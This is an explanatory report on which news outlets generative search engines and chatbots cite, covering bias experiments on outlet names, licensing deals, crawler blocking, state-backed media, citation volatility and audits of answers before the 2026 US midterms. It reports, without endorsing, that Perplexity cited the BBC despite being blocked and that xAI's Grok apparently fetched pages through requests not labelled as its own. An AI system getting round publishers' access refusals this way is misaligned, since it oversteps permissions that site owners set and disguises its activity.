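However, praising a user's plan differs from choosing a source, and all six models date from 2024 or earlier. None of these studies had models choose between articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with equal reliability ratings. Khan and colleagues have published their data, so another researcher could easily match the 60 outlets by reliability and check whether the left-leaning ones still have higher preference percentages.

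Another possible test would use invented outlets. Park and Kim made up left-sounding and right-sounding names, such as *Millennial Times*, and found that these changed the political label that models gave to an article. Adding a right-sounding name built from parts of real ones moved Qwen2.5-72B's average label 0.45 to the right on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). An invented outlet has no record, so this effect must come from the political associations of its name. Park and Kim did not test whether the names also changed which articles models chose. If models chose articles with left-sounding invented names more often, that would be good evidence of a political preference, though models might also infer reliability from how a name sounds.

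### Reducing the effect of names

Park and Kim had GPT-4.1 rewrite the instructions repeatedly to find versions that reduced the influence of outlet names on political labels. After each round, GPT-4.1 received the scores for all earlier versions and wrote a new one. The process stopped after ten rounds, or sooner if the overall score fell below 0.3.

That overall score combines two others, each from 0 to 1. The first measures how much the labels change when an outlet's name is added. The second measures how consistently those changes follow the outlet's politics, for instance by moving right when the name is Fox News. The overall score is the square root of the average of their squares.

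| | Qwen2.5-72B before | Qwen2.5-72B after | Gemma-2-27B before | Gemma-2-27B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the changes | 0.439 | 0.385 | 0.479 | 0.178 |
| Match with the outlet's politics | 0.605 | 0.088 | 0.540 | 0.480 |
| Overall score | 0.529 | 0.279 | 0.510 | 0.362 |

GPT-4.1 produced the final instructions for Qwen after seven rounds, and the researchers then used the same text for Gemma. They conclude that Qwen became insensitive to outlet names, but the scores do not support this, because the size of its label changes fell by only 12%. The changes just no longer followed the outlets' politics. Gemma's changes were much smaller but mostly still went in the expected direction. Gemma's result is probably better for a search engine, because names still affected Qwen's labels almost as much as before, even if unpredictably.

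The final instructions were more than five times as long as the originals. They gave the model an explicitly impartial role and made it assess the article's own signs of bias before choosing a label, which may be why they worked better than a general request for fairness. Khan and colleagues found something similar when models chose between Amazon sellers. GPT-4.1-Nano selected the cheapest offer 70% of the time when told to choose on price, up from 48.4%. Models seem to follow instructions about what to consider more readily than instructions about what to ignore.

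Changing the model itself might have a more lasting effect, but neither team tried it. Park and Kim found that versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral trained to follow instructions were more sensitive to outlet names than the base versions. This suggests that training matters, and developers could look for the cause in that stage, although the base versions also showed the effect.

Yang and Menczer propose training models on expert credibility ratings, or supplying the ratings alongside the articles. If a search engine also hid the outlets' names, the model could take reliability into account without a political cue. But the experts' biases would then carry over into its choices, and the form of the information might matter too. In tests by Khan and colleagues, models often judged an outlet differently when they were given its age in years instead of its founding year.

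## Licensing deals, blocked crawlers and paywalls

In the experiments on outlet names, researchers gave the models the articles to read. A generative search engine has to obtain articles itself, and many publishers now refuse AI companies access or charge for it. An engine might therefore cite some outlets simply because it can read them. There is strong evidence that blocking affects citations, and it can remove an outlet from one engine's citations almost entirely. The evidence for licensing deals is weaker. Neither blocking nor licensing seems to explain why right-leaning outlets receive so few citations.

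### How publishers control access

Publishers usually block a crawler by naming it in robots.txt and barring it from the whole site, but obeying the file is voluntary. A publisher can also set its server to refuse any program that identifies itself as an AI crawler, but this fails if the program identifies itself as an ordinary browser. Paywalls are aimed at readers, but they often also limit crawlers to the headline and the first few lines.

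AI companies often run separate crawlers for training and for search. OpenAI's GPTBot collects text to train models, while OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search. A newspaper that blocks only GPTBot can still be cited by ChatGPT. If it blocks only OAI-SearchBot, its articles may help train a model that rarely cites it. Publishers have less choice with Google's AI Overviews because these draw on the pages Google collects for ordinary search. In 2025, the Independent Publishers Alliance complained to the European Commission that most publishers could not keep their articles out of the overviews without leaving Google's search results, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

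*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of about 3,200 news sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as credible with those of about 500 misinformation sites. In May 2025, 60.0% of the credible sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for credible sites had been 23% in September 2023. More than half of the credible sites barred GPTBot, and 45% barred ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages in response to users' requests.

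The gap in actual access between credible and misinformation sites is probably smaller. When the researchers requested pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of credible sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked the requests.

In Yang's data from the same spring, most rated news citations went to high-quality outlets, although the robots.txt pattern alone would push engines towards unreliable ones. Something else, such as ranking or the model's tendency to favour certain outlets, must outweigh much of that effect. Blocking could produce a left lean only if right-leaning outlets blocked crawlers more often than left-leaning ones, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not compare the two groups.

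A licence lets an AI company use a publisher's work, and sometimes includes a direct supply of it. In July 2023, more than a year before ChatGPT's search launched, the Associated Press licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI. A December 2023 agreement lets ChatGPT summarise articles from Axel Springer, the German owner of *Politico* and *Bild*, including some behind a paywall, with links to the originals. News Corp's 2024 agreement covers new and past articles and is reportedly worth more than $250 million, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). The paper counts about 280 content licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026.

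### OpenAI's partners among its most cited outlets

If licences affect citations, OpenAI's models should cite its partners heavily. As a check, the table lists eight of the outlets the models cited most in Yang's data, which cover March to May 2025.

| Outlet | Public agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Reuters | None known |
| Associated Press | July 2023 |
| *Financial Times* | April 2024 |
| Axios | January 2025 |
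| *Time* | June 2024 |
| *El País* | March 2024, through its owner Prisa Media |
| *The Atlantic* | May 2024 |
| *Le Monde* | March 2024 |

Seven of the eight had signed licensing deals before Yang's data begin. Most news outlets have no such deal, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But OpenAI had good reason to sign with large, well-regarded publishers, and its models might have cited them anyway. Small publishers seldom get such deals, and *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) expects this to concentrate the market further.

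Reuters, the most cited of the eight, does not fit the pattern. It had licensing agreements with Microsoft and Meta by November 2024, and OpenAI has used Microsoft's Bing for search, so Reuters articles could have reached ChatGPT through Microsoft. An unannounced contract is also possible, but nobody has shown that either explanation is correct.

Reuters and the Associated Press are also news agencies, whose reports other outlets reprint. A model's training data will include their names on articles from all over the web, and the model may have learned to treat them as standard sources. An engine can often find the same text on many other sites, so citing reuters.com suggests that it favours the original publisher, perhaps because of the agency's reputation or because the original is easier to reach. The Associated Press's deal was for part of its archive, so the deal probably doesn't explain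 citations of the agency's current news.

In a test for Poynter (2024), an American journalism institute, Alex Mahadevan searched for news on ChatGPT the day after its search feature launched. Of the first 100 links, 68 led to sites covered by OpenAI's deals with a small group of companies. The other 32 included links to Wikipedia and both presidential candidates' websites. For news about three Florida cities, ChatGPT linked to the *New York Post*, *The Sun* and *People*, all owned by OpenAI partners, and to two property blogs, but not to the state's largest newspapers. The test covered only one person's searches on one day, and Mahadevan did not count how often Google linked to the same partners.

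OpenAI's Adam Fry had told the technology site The Verge that partners "won't be automatically given higher priority in queries". That could be true even if Mahadevan's result is typical, because partners would dominate without any ranking boost if ChatGPT could read their articles and few others.

A licence does not guarantee citations, however. In IPPR's British test, ChatGPT used *The Guardian* far more than any other outlet. *The Sun* appeared in only 1% of its answers, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, although News Corp's agreement covers it. Both papers are licensed, so having a licence cannot explain the gap. *The Guardian* is on the left and *The Sun* on the right, but they also differ in reputation and in the kind of news they specialise in.

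OpenAI's partners also include publishers on both sides of American politics, such as News Corp, which owns the conservative *New York Post*, and Vox Media, which owns the left-leaning *Vox*. Licensing therefore better explains why a few outlets get so many of OpenAI's citations than why those citations lean left.

The best evidence that partnerships matter comes from Minici and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o-mini ranked OpenAI's partners higher than other systems ranked the same outlets. Comparing citations before and after a deal was signed would give stronger evidence. *The Washington Post* announced its agreement with OpenAI on 22 April 2025, during the period Yang studied, and the conversations Yang used are public. If the newspaper's share of citations rose after that date in OpenAI's answers but not in Google's or Perplexity's, the agreement would be the likely cause.

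### Outlets that blocked or sued

The BBC provides much clearer evidence about blocking. It was absent from ChatGPT's answers in the British test, but IPPR found it in 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews and 36% of Perplexity's answers. The other engines found plenty of relevant BBC articles, so a lack of them cannot explain the difference. OpenAI confirmed the reason when a spokesperson told City AM that the company respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News not to have their content in ChatGPT's responses.

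Tobitt reports that Perplexity cited the BBC even though the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers. Blocking reliably removes an outlet from an engine's citations only if the engine's owner cooperates, because the engine can ignore robots.txt or get information about a page from another company's search index.

Engines differ just as much when every question comes from BBC reporting. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, the study behind the Stanford HAI figures on six chatbots, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC articles published the same day. Grok 4 often cited the BBC, while GPT-5 almost never did. The researchers suspect that Grok's owner, xAI, follows crawling rules less strictly. They cite a security company's report that a single request to Grok produced 16 page requests from 12 internet addresses, none of them labelled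 as xAI or Grok.

GPT-5 still answered 85.0% of the questions correctly, so it usually found the same facts on other sites. The BBC lost its citations by blocking, but most of the facts it had reported still appeared in the answers.

Lawsuits can have a similar effect. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and several regional newspapers followed. In Mahadevan's test, ChatGPT declined to give excerpts from one of them, the South Florida *Sun Sentinel*, because of the legal proceedings. It gave similar responses about *The New York Times*. In the audit by Minici and colleagues, the *Times* was also less prominent in the chatbots' lists than in Google News. But the audit included models from Anthropic and Google, so a dispute with OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation.

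A publisher can also refuse one company and sell to another, so the outlets an engine can use depend partly on who owns the engine. *The New York Times* licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025 while it was still suing OpenAI. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists this agreement among many others.

### State-backed outlets that are free to read

When prominent newspapers block crawlers or charge readers, generative search engines may instead cite outlets that do neither. In *AI-Amplified Narratives*, Siskind (2026) argues that this benefits media backed by foreign governments, and presents citations of such media as a threat to American national security. The memo comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Iran and strongly supports Israel.

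In October and November 2025, FDD researchers put about 180 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, split equally among the war in Gaza, the war in Ukraine and the tensions between China and Taiwan. For each conflict, they wrote 20 neutral questions and two slanted versions of each. They ended every prompt with "Cite your sources" and entered it in a new chat.

State-aligned outlets appeared in 57% of the responses. Al Jazeera, which the Qatari government largely funds, appeared for 70% of the neutral questions on Gaza, 65% of those worded in Israel's favour, and 30% of the neutral questions on Taiwan. Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency appeared for 37% of all Gaza questions. For 20% of the neutral questions on Ukraine, the systems cited the Russian news agency TASS or the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish Russian state-controlled news.

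The percentages for individual outlets are probably shares of questions, not answers. Siskind reports that Al Jazeera came up 52% of the time and received 228 citations. Three systems answering 180 questions would give about 540 answers, and 52% of those would require at least 281 citations, more than the reported total. If a question counts whenever any of the three systems cited Al Jazeera, the 70% figure is less striking. Each system could have cited it in only a third of its answers, because the chance that at least one of three does so is 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%. The sample is also small, since 70% is 14 of 20 questions.

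The 57% figure also depends on FDD's labels, which its regional experts assigned by hand to every source. They did not count the BBC as state-aligned, because it has editorial independence, but they counted Al Jazeera, citing its funding, its links to Qatar's ruling family and the country's lack of press freedom. Al Jazeera was by far the most cited outlet on their list, so anyone who considers it an ordinary news organisation with a point of view would get a lower figure.

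Siskind's explanation is that Al Jazeera has no paywall, does not block the main search crawlers and offers more than a million free articles. By contrast, a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream found that 71% of major news sites block the crawlers that AI systems use for retrieval. The memo's claim that leading AI companies do not pay for access is too strong, given the number of licensing deals. But the explanation is plausible, and Suzgun and colleagues also found Al Jazeera's English site and Anadolu among the ten most cited domains, though their questions included news from the BBC's Arabic and Turkish services, which would favour both outlets.

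Relevance could explain many of the citations on Gaza. Israel kept foreign journalists from entering the territory independently during the war, while Al Jazeera had reporters there. This does not explain why Al Jazeera appeared for 30% of the neutral questions on Taiwan, where free access seems a better explanation. To separate the effects of relevance and free access, researchers would need to compare free and paywalled outlets that cover the same events equally well.

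The study also lacks a full baseline. Siskind describes checking four questions on Google. Claude had cited Pravda for one of them, and ChatGPT had cited Al Mayadeen, an outlet linked to Hezbollah, for the other three. Neither site was in Google's first 100 results for those questions. The engines evidently reach some obscure propaganda sites that a Google user would not see, but four questions chosen for their unusual citations can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

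### Citations that change within days

Publishers' contracts and robots.txt files usually change slowly, whereas ChatGPT's citations can change very quickly. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, November 2026), an article on the trade site Search Engine Land, reported that ChatGPT's citations to major publishers had fallen by up to 90%. The publishers' Google rankings had stayed stable, so the cause was probably a change in ChatGPT or its access to their articles, not a general loss of visibility. The typical fall may have been much smaller, since "up to 90%" describes the worst case.

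SISTRIX, a German company that sells search-tracking software, published more detailed figures on an earlier shift in ChatGPT's citations. It collected 100,000 German-language ChatGPT answers a day for 38 days. On most days, 1% to 2% of the citations moved to different domains, but 47% moved over 22 and 23 May 2026, when ChatGPT switched from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.5.

| Outlet | Citations per 10,000 answers, 18–21 May | 26–29 May |
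|---|---|---|
| *Welt* | 427 | 850 |
| *Bild* | 244 | 447 |
| *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* | 83 | 185 |

All three papers are on the conservative side of the German press, so an audit of political leaning could have given noticeably different results before and after the switch. Licensing does not explain the change, at least for *Welt* and *Bild*, because Axel Springer's agreement with OpenAI was already more than two years old by then. SISTRIX warns that OpenAI may have changed the retrieval system at the same time as the model, but outsiders cannot check this.

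A partner can also lose citations quickly. Reddit has had an agreement with OpenAI since 2024, but its share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83% to 0.52% in August 2026, according to data from the tracking company Promptwatch in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Promptwatch cautioned that a fault in its data collection might be responsible. By November, Reddit topped *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025), a list that the marketing software company Ahrefs keeps up to date. Either Reddit's share recovered or the two companies' prompts give very different results.

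Similar swings have happened before. Reddit's citations rose by 87% in the summer of 2025, according to figures from the tracking company Profound in MarTech's *ChatGPT traffic to websites is down 52% in a month*, and Semrush recorded a sharp drop that September. seoClarity found that ChatGPT's citations fell in March and April 2026 and rebounded in May. These companies all sell tracking services, so they benefit if clients believe that citations are volatile. But they use separate data, so they are unlikely to all be wrong about the instability.

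Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reports that government health, research and regulatory sites rose in ChatGPT's US citation rankings, while sites that publish explanatory articles fell. ChatGPT produced most of its answers to logged-out free users without searching.

A single audit therefore measures an engine as it was in a particular week. An audit of ChatGPT's German sources that ended on 21 May 2026 and another that began on 24 May could have correctly reported different results. Yang's figures for OpenAI predate all these shifts, so they are not a reliable description of ChatGPT today. It would help to repeat the same queries every few weeks, record the model version and test the product people use. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reports that OpenAI's programming interface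 only partly reproduces ChatGPT's citations.

### What companies disclose

OpenAI's public explanation of how ChatGPT chooses sources is brief. Its spokesperson told City AM that ChatGPT "draws from a broad range of publicly available sources relevant to the question". That statement leaves out how the system ranks those sources and whether it handles a partner's articles differently once it has found them. IPPR's *AI's got news for you* says AI companies make "invisible editorial choices".

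According to Digital Watch's *AI news needs ‘nutrition labels’, UK think tank says*, IPPR proposes standard labels showing which sources an answer relies on, and a British licensing system through which publishers could negotiate with technology companies. Siskind proposes that AI companies label state-aligned outlets and rank them lower, and that the American government demand information about citation patterns from companies that sell it AI systems.

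The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but not of the pages their systems retrieve. A 2019 EU regulation required search engines to publish the main factors behind their rankings, but its drafters had lists of links in mind. Neither law makes a company disclose which pages it considered for a particular answer, or whether it was paying the outlets it cited.

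## Sources behind chatbot answers before elections

During the campaign for the November 2026 US midterms, several teams checked which pages chatbots cited when answering voters' questions. Different models drew on largely different sources, and some often cited partisan websites made to look like local newspapers. There is less evidence on whether such sources tilt the answers, and even less on whether the answers change votes.

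### Five models and 35 Senate races

Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races every day from 17 October to 3 November. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model, race and day. The question was open-ended, so it left each model to select whether a voter needed practical details about voting, the candidates' positions or the latest polls.

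The researchers also recorded what the models searched for, which is not visible in most audits. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and searched mainly for positions. Grok searched for almost everything, including how to vote.

The citations differed just as much. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' campaign sites. More than half of Claude's went to news, and Wikipedia and polls were also prominent. Claude almost never cited a government or campaign site. The searches may explain part of this difference, since a search for a candidate's positions is likely to turn up the campaign's website and a search for polls is likely to turn up news. Giving GPT Claude's searches and checking whether it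 still cited campaign sites would show how much they explain.

GPT's citations of campaign websites would not show up in most audits of political leaning, because researchers usually leave these highly partisan sites unrated. Citing them need not tilt an answer if GPT links to both candidates in a race, and readers can at least see whose site it is. A count of campaign citations for each party in each race would be useful, because a candidate whose website has little content could easily be cited less often.

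Official sites matter most for questions about registration, deadlines and polling places. *AI and Elections*, a report from the American non-profit States United Democracy Center, covers a first round of 497 answers in six states from September and October 2025, 281 from ChatGPT and 216 from Google's AI. The full study ran into the winter and reached nearly 1,000 answers. States United reports that, across the full study, the systems directed voters to their state's election website less than half the time. This is a stricter test than counting citations, because an answer can cite a state website without telling the voter to go there.

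Around 2 February 2026, while that study was under way, Google's system began replacing some written summaries with plain lists of links, as a traditional search engine would. The change was more noticeable for election queries than for others. The lists did not consistently link to official sites either.

### Which outlets each model used most

For four of the five models, Miyazaki and Thompson name the news outlet that the model relied on most.

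| Model | Most-used news outlet |
|---|---|
| GPT | Associated Press |
| Claude | Yahoo |
| Gemini | PBS |
| Grok | *The New York Times* |

The result for GPT fits Yang's 2025 data, in which the Associated Press was the second most cited outlet for OpenAI's models. Grok's use of *The New York Times* surprised the researchers, but the newspaper was also among Grok's leading sources in the conversations users shared publicly in 2025.

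Yahoo is harder to interpret because it republishes articles from many other outlets. Its leaning score is therefore even less reliable than usual as a guide to any single article. An audit will also miss the original publisher, which may have blocked the model's crawler on its own site.

Most pairs of models had less than 10% of their sources in common when they answered the same question on the same day. If the figure is a Jaccard similarity and each model cited ten pages, the two models in such a pair shared at most one page. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* reports much more overlap between two runs of the same query on Gemini, so random variation between runs is unlikely to be the main reason. Two people who ask different chatbots about the same Senate race will therefore read summaries of mostly different pages, though those pages could still lean the same way politically.

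Some models also cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls. Kalshi's prices reflect a candidate's chance of winning rather than the share of the vote that polls estimate. A candidate who leads by 52% to 48% in reliable polls may well have a 70% chance of winning, and a reader who mistakes the 70% for a share of the vote will think the race is lopsided.

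### A voter guide that chatbots found

Besides established outlets, some chatbots often cited the Ballot Brief, an obscure election site that one man built using AI. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes tests by *The Washington Post* in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to questions about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from non-profit organisations, but it often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests.

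Werdmuller describes the site's owner as right-wing and the site as an attempt to influence what chatbots say. The citation rates support the narrower conclusion that one person could get a new site into a large share of answers. They don't establish that its pages lean right, though the owner's politics are a reason to check.

Sites created for the 2026 elections would be hard to check with the usual methods. DomainDemo's data end in 2022, so these sites have no scores. An audit of Copilot that relied on its scores would drop one such site, the Ballot Brief, as unrated, even if the site appeared in three quarters of the answers.

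### Partisan sites styled as local news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited chatbots' use of "pink slime" sites, which are partisan but present themselves as independent local news. Its analysts described the results in *Politico* in September 2026, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their article at length. They chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and gave seven chatbots prompts about candidates and issues that those sites had recently covered, which produced 168 answers, 24 per chatbot. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

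| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |
| All seven | 81 of 168 | 48.2% |

The difference between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the order of the chatbots between them means little, because a single answer changes a chatbot's percentage by more than four points.

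NewsGuard asked only about matters that the 12 sites had covered. This is a good way to test whether chatbots filter the sites out, but it makes the 48.2% a poor estimate of how often ordinary voters see them in answers about elections. Voters who ask about other subjects will presumably see these sites much less.

Only one of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site noted that the site was partisan. The published figure is one in 168, which includes answers that cited no such site. In 13 of the 168 answers (7.7%), partisan sites were the only sources cited in the text, although other sources appeared in a list at the end.

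Left-leaning sites appeared in 61 answers (36.3%) and right-leaning ones in 20 (11.9%). These add up to 81, the total number of answers that cited either kind, so no answer cited both. The analysts think the imbalance may have more to do with how often the progressive sites publish than with any bias in the chatbots. That explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, because the right-leaning sites had also covered some of the subjects in the prompts. Counting the articles each side had published on each subject would provide a baseline and help settle the question.

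### Who runs the sites

Readers can learn very little about these sites from their names. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes three publications in Alaska, where both parties were competing for a Senate seat. American Independent Media runs *The Alaska Independent*, and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, runs *The Alaska Navigator*. The *Juneau Independent*, which reported on who ran the other two, has no connection with *The Alaska Independent*.

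According to Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites*, One Nation had at least six such sites in states with important Senate races. The article identified them from disclosures in ads on Meta's platforms. They included *Ohio Pulse*, *Iowa Voice* and *Peach State Post*, which called itself "Georgia's Premier News Source". One Nation had spent between $198,900 and $274,640 promoting them.

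Learned preferences also can't easily explain why models cite sites this new. *The Alaska Independent* registered its web address on 30 May 2026, so a model that finished training before then can't have learned that the site is reliable or on the left. If the model cites the site anyway, the likelier causes are that the search returned it and that few other pages covered the subject. A reassuring local name may also help, since even invented names influenced the models that Park and Kim tested.

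NPR, the American public radio network, investigated a similar group of sites that mostly promoted Democrats. Smith (2026) summarises NPR's findings in *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats*, on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection. The group has ten "local news" sites, and nobody has identified who runs it. One of them, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, had published only 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a Democrat running for Congress in Michigan's 4th district.

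When asked which candidates in that district care about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann first, credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan" and included the *Beacon* among its sources. The order may have been fair, since McCann's campaign could have published the most detailed plan. But ranking candidates by published detail favors whoever has the most text online, and 16 friendly stories add to that text. Asking the same question with the *Beacon* removed from the search results would show whether it affected the answer.

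### Labels beside the citations

NewsGuard sells reliability ratings, and an audit in which chatbots cite poor sources without warning is good publicity for them. This commercial interest is no reason to doubt the counts, but it is relevant because NewsGuard also chose the sites and the prompts.

In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension would work inside ChatGPT and Gemini and display a rating beside every source they cite. According to Mozilla's page for the Firefox version, each site has a trust score from 0 to 100, a level ranging from "High Credibility" to "Proceed with Caution", and a longer report, called a Nutrition Label, on its ownership, financing, content and history. The extension costs $4.95 a month, according to Novaknown.

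The section on ownership includes information missing from 80 of the 81 answers. A voter who opened the report on *The Alaska Navigator* could learn that a political group pays for it, assuming NewsGuard had already reviewed the site. But the voter must first subscribe and open the report, and Pew's browsing data suggest that very few people follow up the sources of an AI answer. The labels are also added after the model has written the answer, so a low score beside a link does not change any wording that a partisan site has shaped.

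According to NewsGuard, its own chatbot writes answers only from sites that the company rates as generally reliable, about 12,000 of the more than 36,000 its staff have reviewed. This excludes sites that imitate local newspapers, but it would also exclude a real local newspaper founded this year until the company rated it.

### From a false source to a false answer

A source's effect on an answer is clearest when the source invents facts. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Because the accusation was made up, the tools almost certainly took it from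 the video or from pages that repeated it. This is strong evidence that a false source can produce a false answer, but one episode can't show how often that happens.

*Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (The Star, 2026) reports a broader test, in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. This alarming figure combines three kinds of failure, and an accurate and balanced answer with one poor source would presumably count as a failure. To connect the sources with the bias, one would have to check whether, among answers to the same question, those with worse sources were also more slanted.

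With true but selective information, the link between the outlets a model cites and the facts it repeats is weaker than one might expect. In the test by Lai and colleagues, two models that had favoured citing left-leaning outlets elsewhere still repeated a larger share of the slanted facts from the right than from the left.

### Neutral questions before two elections in 2024

In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) measured whom search engines and chatbots mentioned, rather than which outlets they cited, before the European Parliament and American presidential elections of 2024. Programs that imitated human users queried Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from five European countries and 15 American counties. The researchers put similar questions to ChatGPT, which had no web access in this test, and to Copilot, which did.

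They used neutral queries that named no party or politician, such as "European elections 2024" and "Who should I vote for". They collected 4,358 first pages of results from the search engines and 205 answers from the two chatbots. They picked out every party, politician and ideology in the search results' links and headlines and in the full text of the chatbots' answers, and sorted the European ones into five groups from radical left to radical right.

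To judge whether a party was overrepresented or underrepresented in an engine's results, the researchers compared its share of mentions with its share of the vote at the previous election, its current polling, and the share of stories in popular news outlets that mentioned it. Suppose a party won 10% of the vote last time, now polls at 15%, and appears in 20% of political news stories. If it receives 30% of the mentions, it is overrepresented on all three measures. If it receives 17%, it is overrepresented compared with votes and polls but underrepresented compared with the news.

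In Europe, the search engines mentioned the radical right more than past votes, polls or news coverage would predict. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, it received more mentions than all the other groups combined. Google in Germany and Austria was an exception to the general pattern. Because three very different baselines agree, this finding is more reliable than most claims of bias, which tend to depend on only one.

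The measure counts mentions whether or not they are favorable, so a headline warning of a radical-right victory counts the same as one celebrating it. Most mentions of the radical right were in news stories. The measure also leaves out most of the search results, which led to general election sites. The share of results that mentioned any party or politician ranged from 7% for Bing in Europe to 59% for Google in the United States.

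In the United States, the two parties received similar numbers of mentions, with the Republicans slightly ahead, so the researchers also asked which issues mattered most. They sorted the issues in the results by whether surveys had found them more important to Republican or Democratic voters. On Google, 83% of the issues mattered more to Republicans. Without the economy, which matters to most voters, the figure fell to 62%. The paper's abstract says that the other search engines favoured Democratic issues, but its results section makes the much weaker claim that their distribution was "relatively balanced".

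Several audits that rate outlets found that Google's news results come from outlets scoring slightly left of zero, while here Google's results gave more space to the issues that Republicans care about. Both findings can be true, because a left-leaning newspaper may write about immigration every day in the weeks before an election. The audits used different queries in different years, but together they are a good reason not to infer which issues a results page emphasises from the outlets on it.

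### What the two chatbots add

Damião and colleagues describe the chatbots' answers as more balanced than the search results, with some overrepresentation of the radical right and the Greens. The evidence is thin because the 128 European answers come to only about 13 for each chatbot in each country, and the researchers had to exclude those in which the chatbot refused to reply.

Comparing the two chatbots is still useful because only Copilot could search. If skewed search results were the main cause of skewed answers, Copilot should have resembled the search engines more closely than ChatGPT did. In Europe, however, ChatGPT and all four search engines mentioned the radical right most often, while Copilot did not. ChatGPT had no pages to read, so its pattern must have come from its training or from the wording of the questions.

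In the United States, though, Copilot's mix of issues closely resembled that of Bing, which Microsoft also owns. The search results may therefore have shaped Copilot's answers on American issues but not on European parties, or one of the two patterns may be due to chance in a small sample. Putting the same questions to the same model with search on and off would be a better test.

### Whether slanted results move voters

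Experiments cited by Damião and colleagues suggest that search engine rankings favouring one candidate can shift the voting intentions of up to 20% of undecided voters.

The effect on a real election would be much smaller. Suppose 10% of voters are undecided. Pew found in February 2026 that 13% of American adults used chatbots to get news, as Novaknown reports. If the same is true of undecided voters, and slanted answers swayed a fifth of those who use chatbots, they would sway 0.26% of the electorate, or about one voter in 400. That could decide a very close race, but only if the chatbots all slanted the same way. Miyazaki and Thompson found little overlap between models' sources, which gives some reason to doubt that they would.

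The effect of ranked links on voters may not predict the effect of a written answer. Someone who distrusts the first link can scroll to the next, whereas an answer that puts one candidate first gives the reader a finished comparison. In Li and Aral's experiment, even broken links raised trust, so a citation to the *Kalamazoo Beacon* might well make an answer seem more credible than the site warrants. But a chatbot user can also ask for the case against a candidate and get it in seconds. An experiment could settle some of this by showing voters a chatbot's answers with and without the partisan sites among its sources, then asking whom they support.

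Any effect is likely to be largest in minor races. Miyazaki and Thompson write that an earlier paper from their group, on AI in Japanese politics, led commentators to discuss how AI might reward partisan content and distort races that voters know little about. The American cases support that worry somewhat. In a single congressional district, 16 stories about one candidate may be much of what a search can find, whereas a partisan site covering a contested Senate race competes with extensive national reporting.
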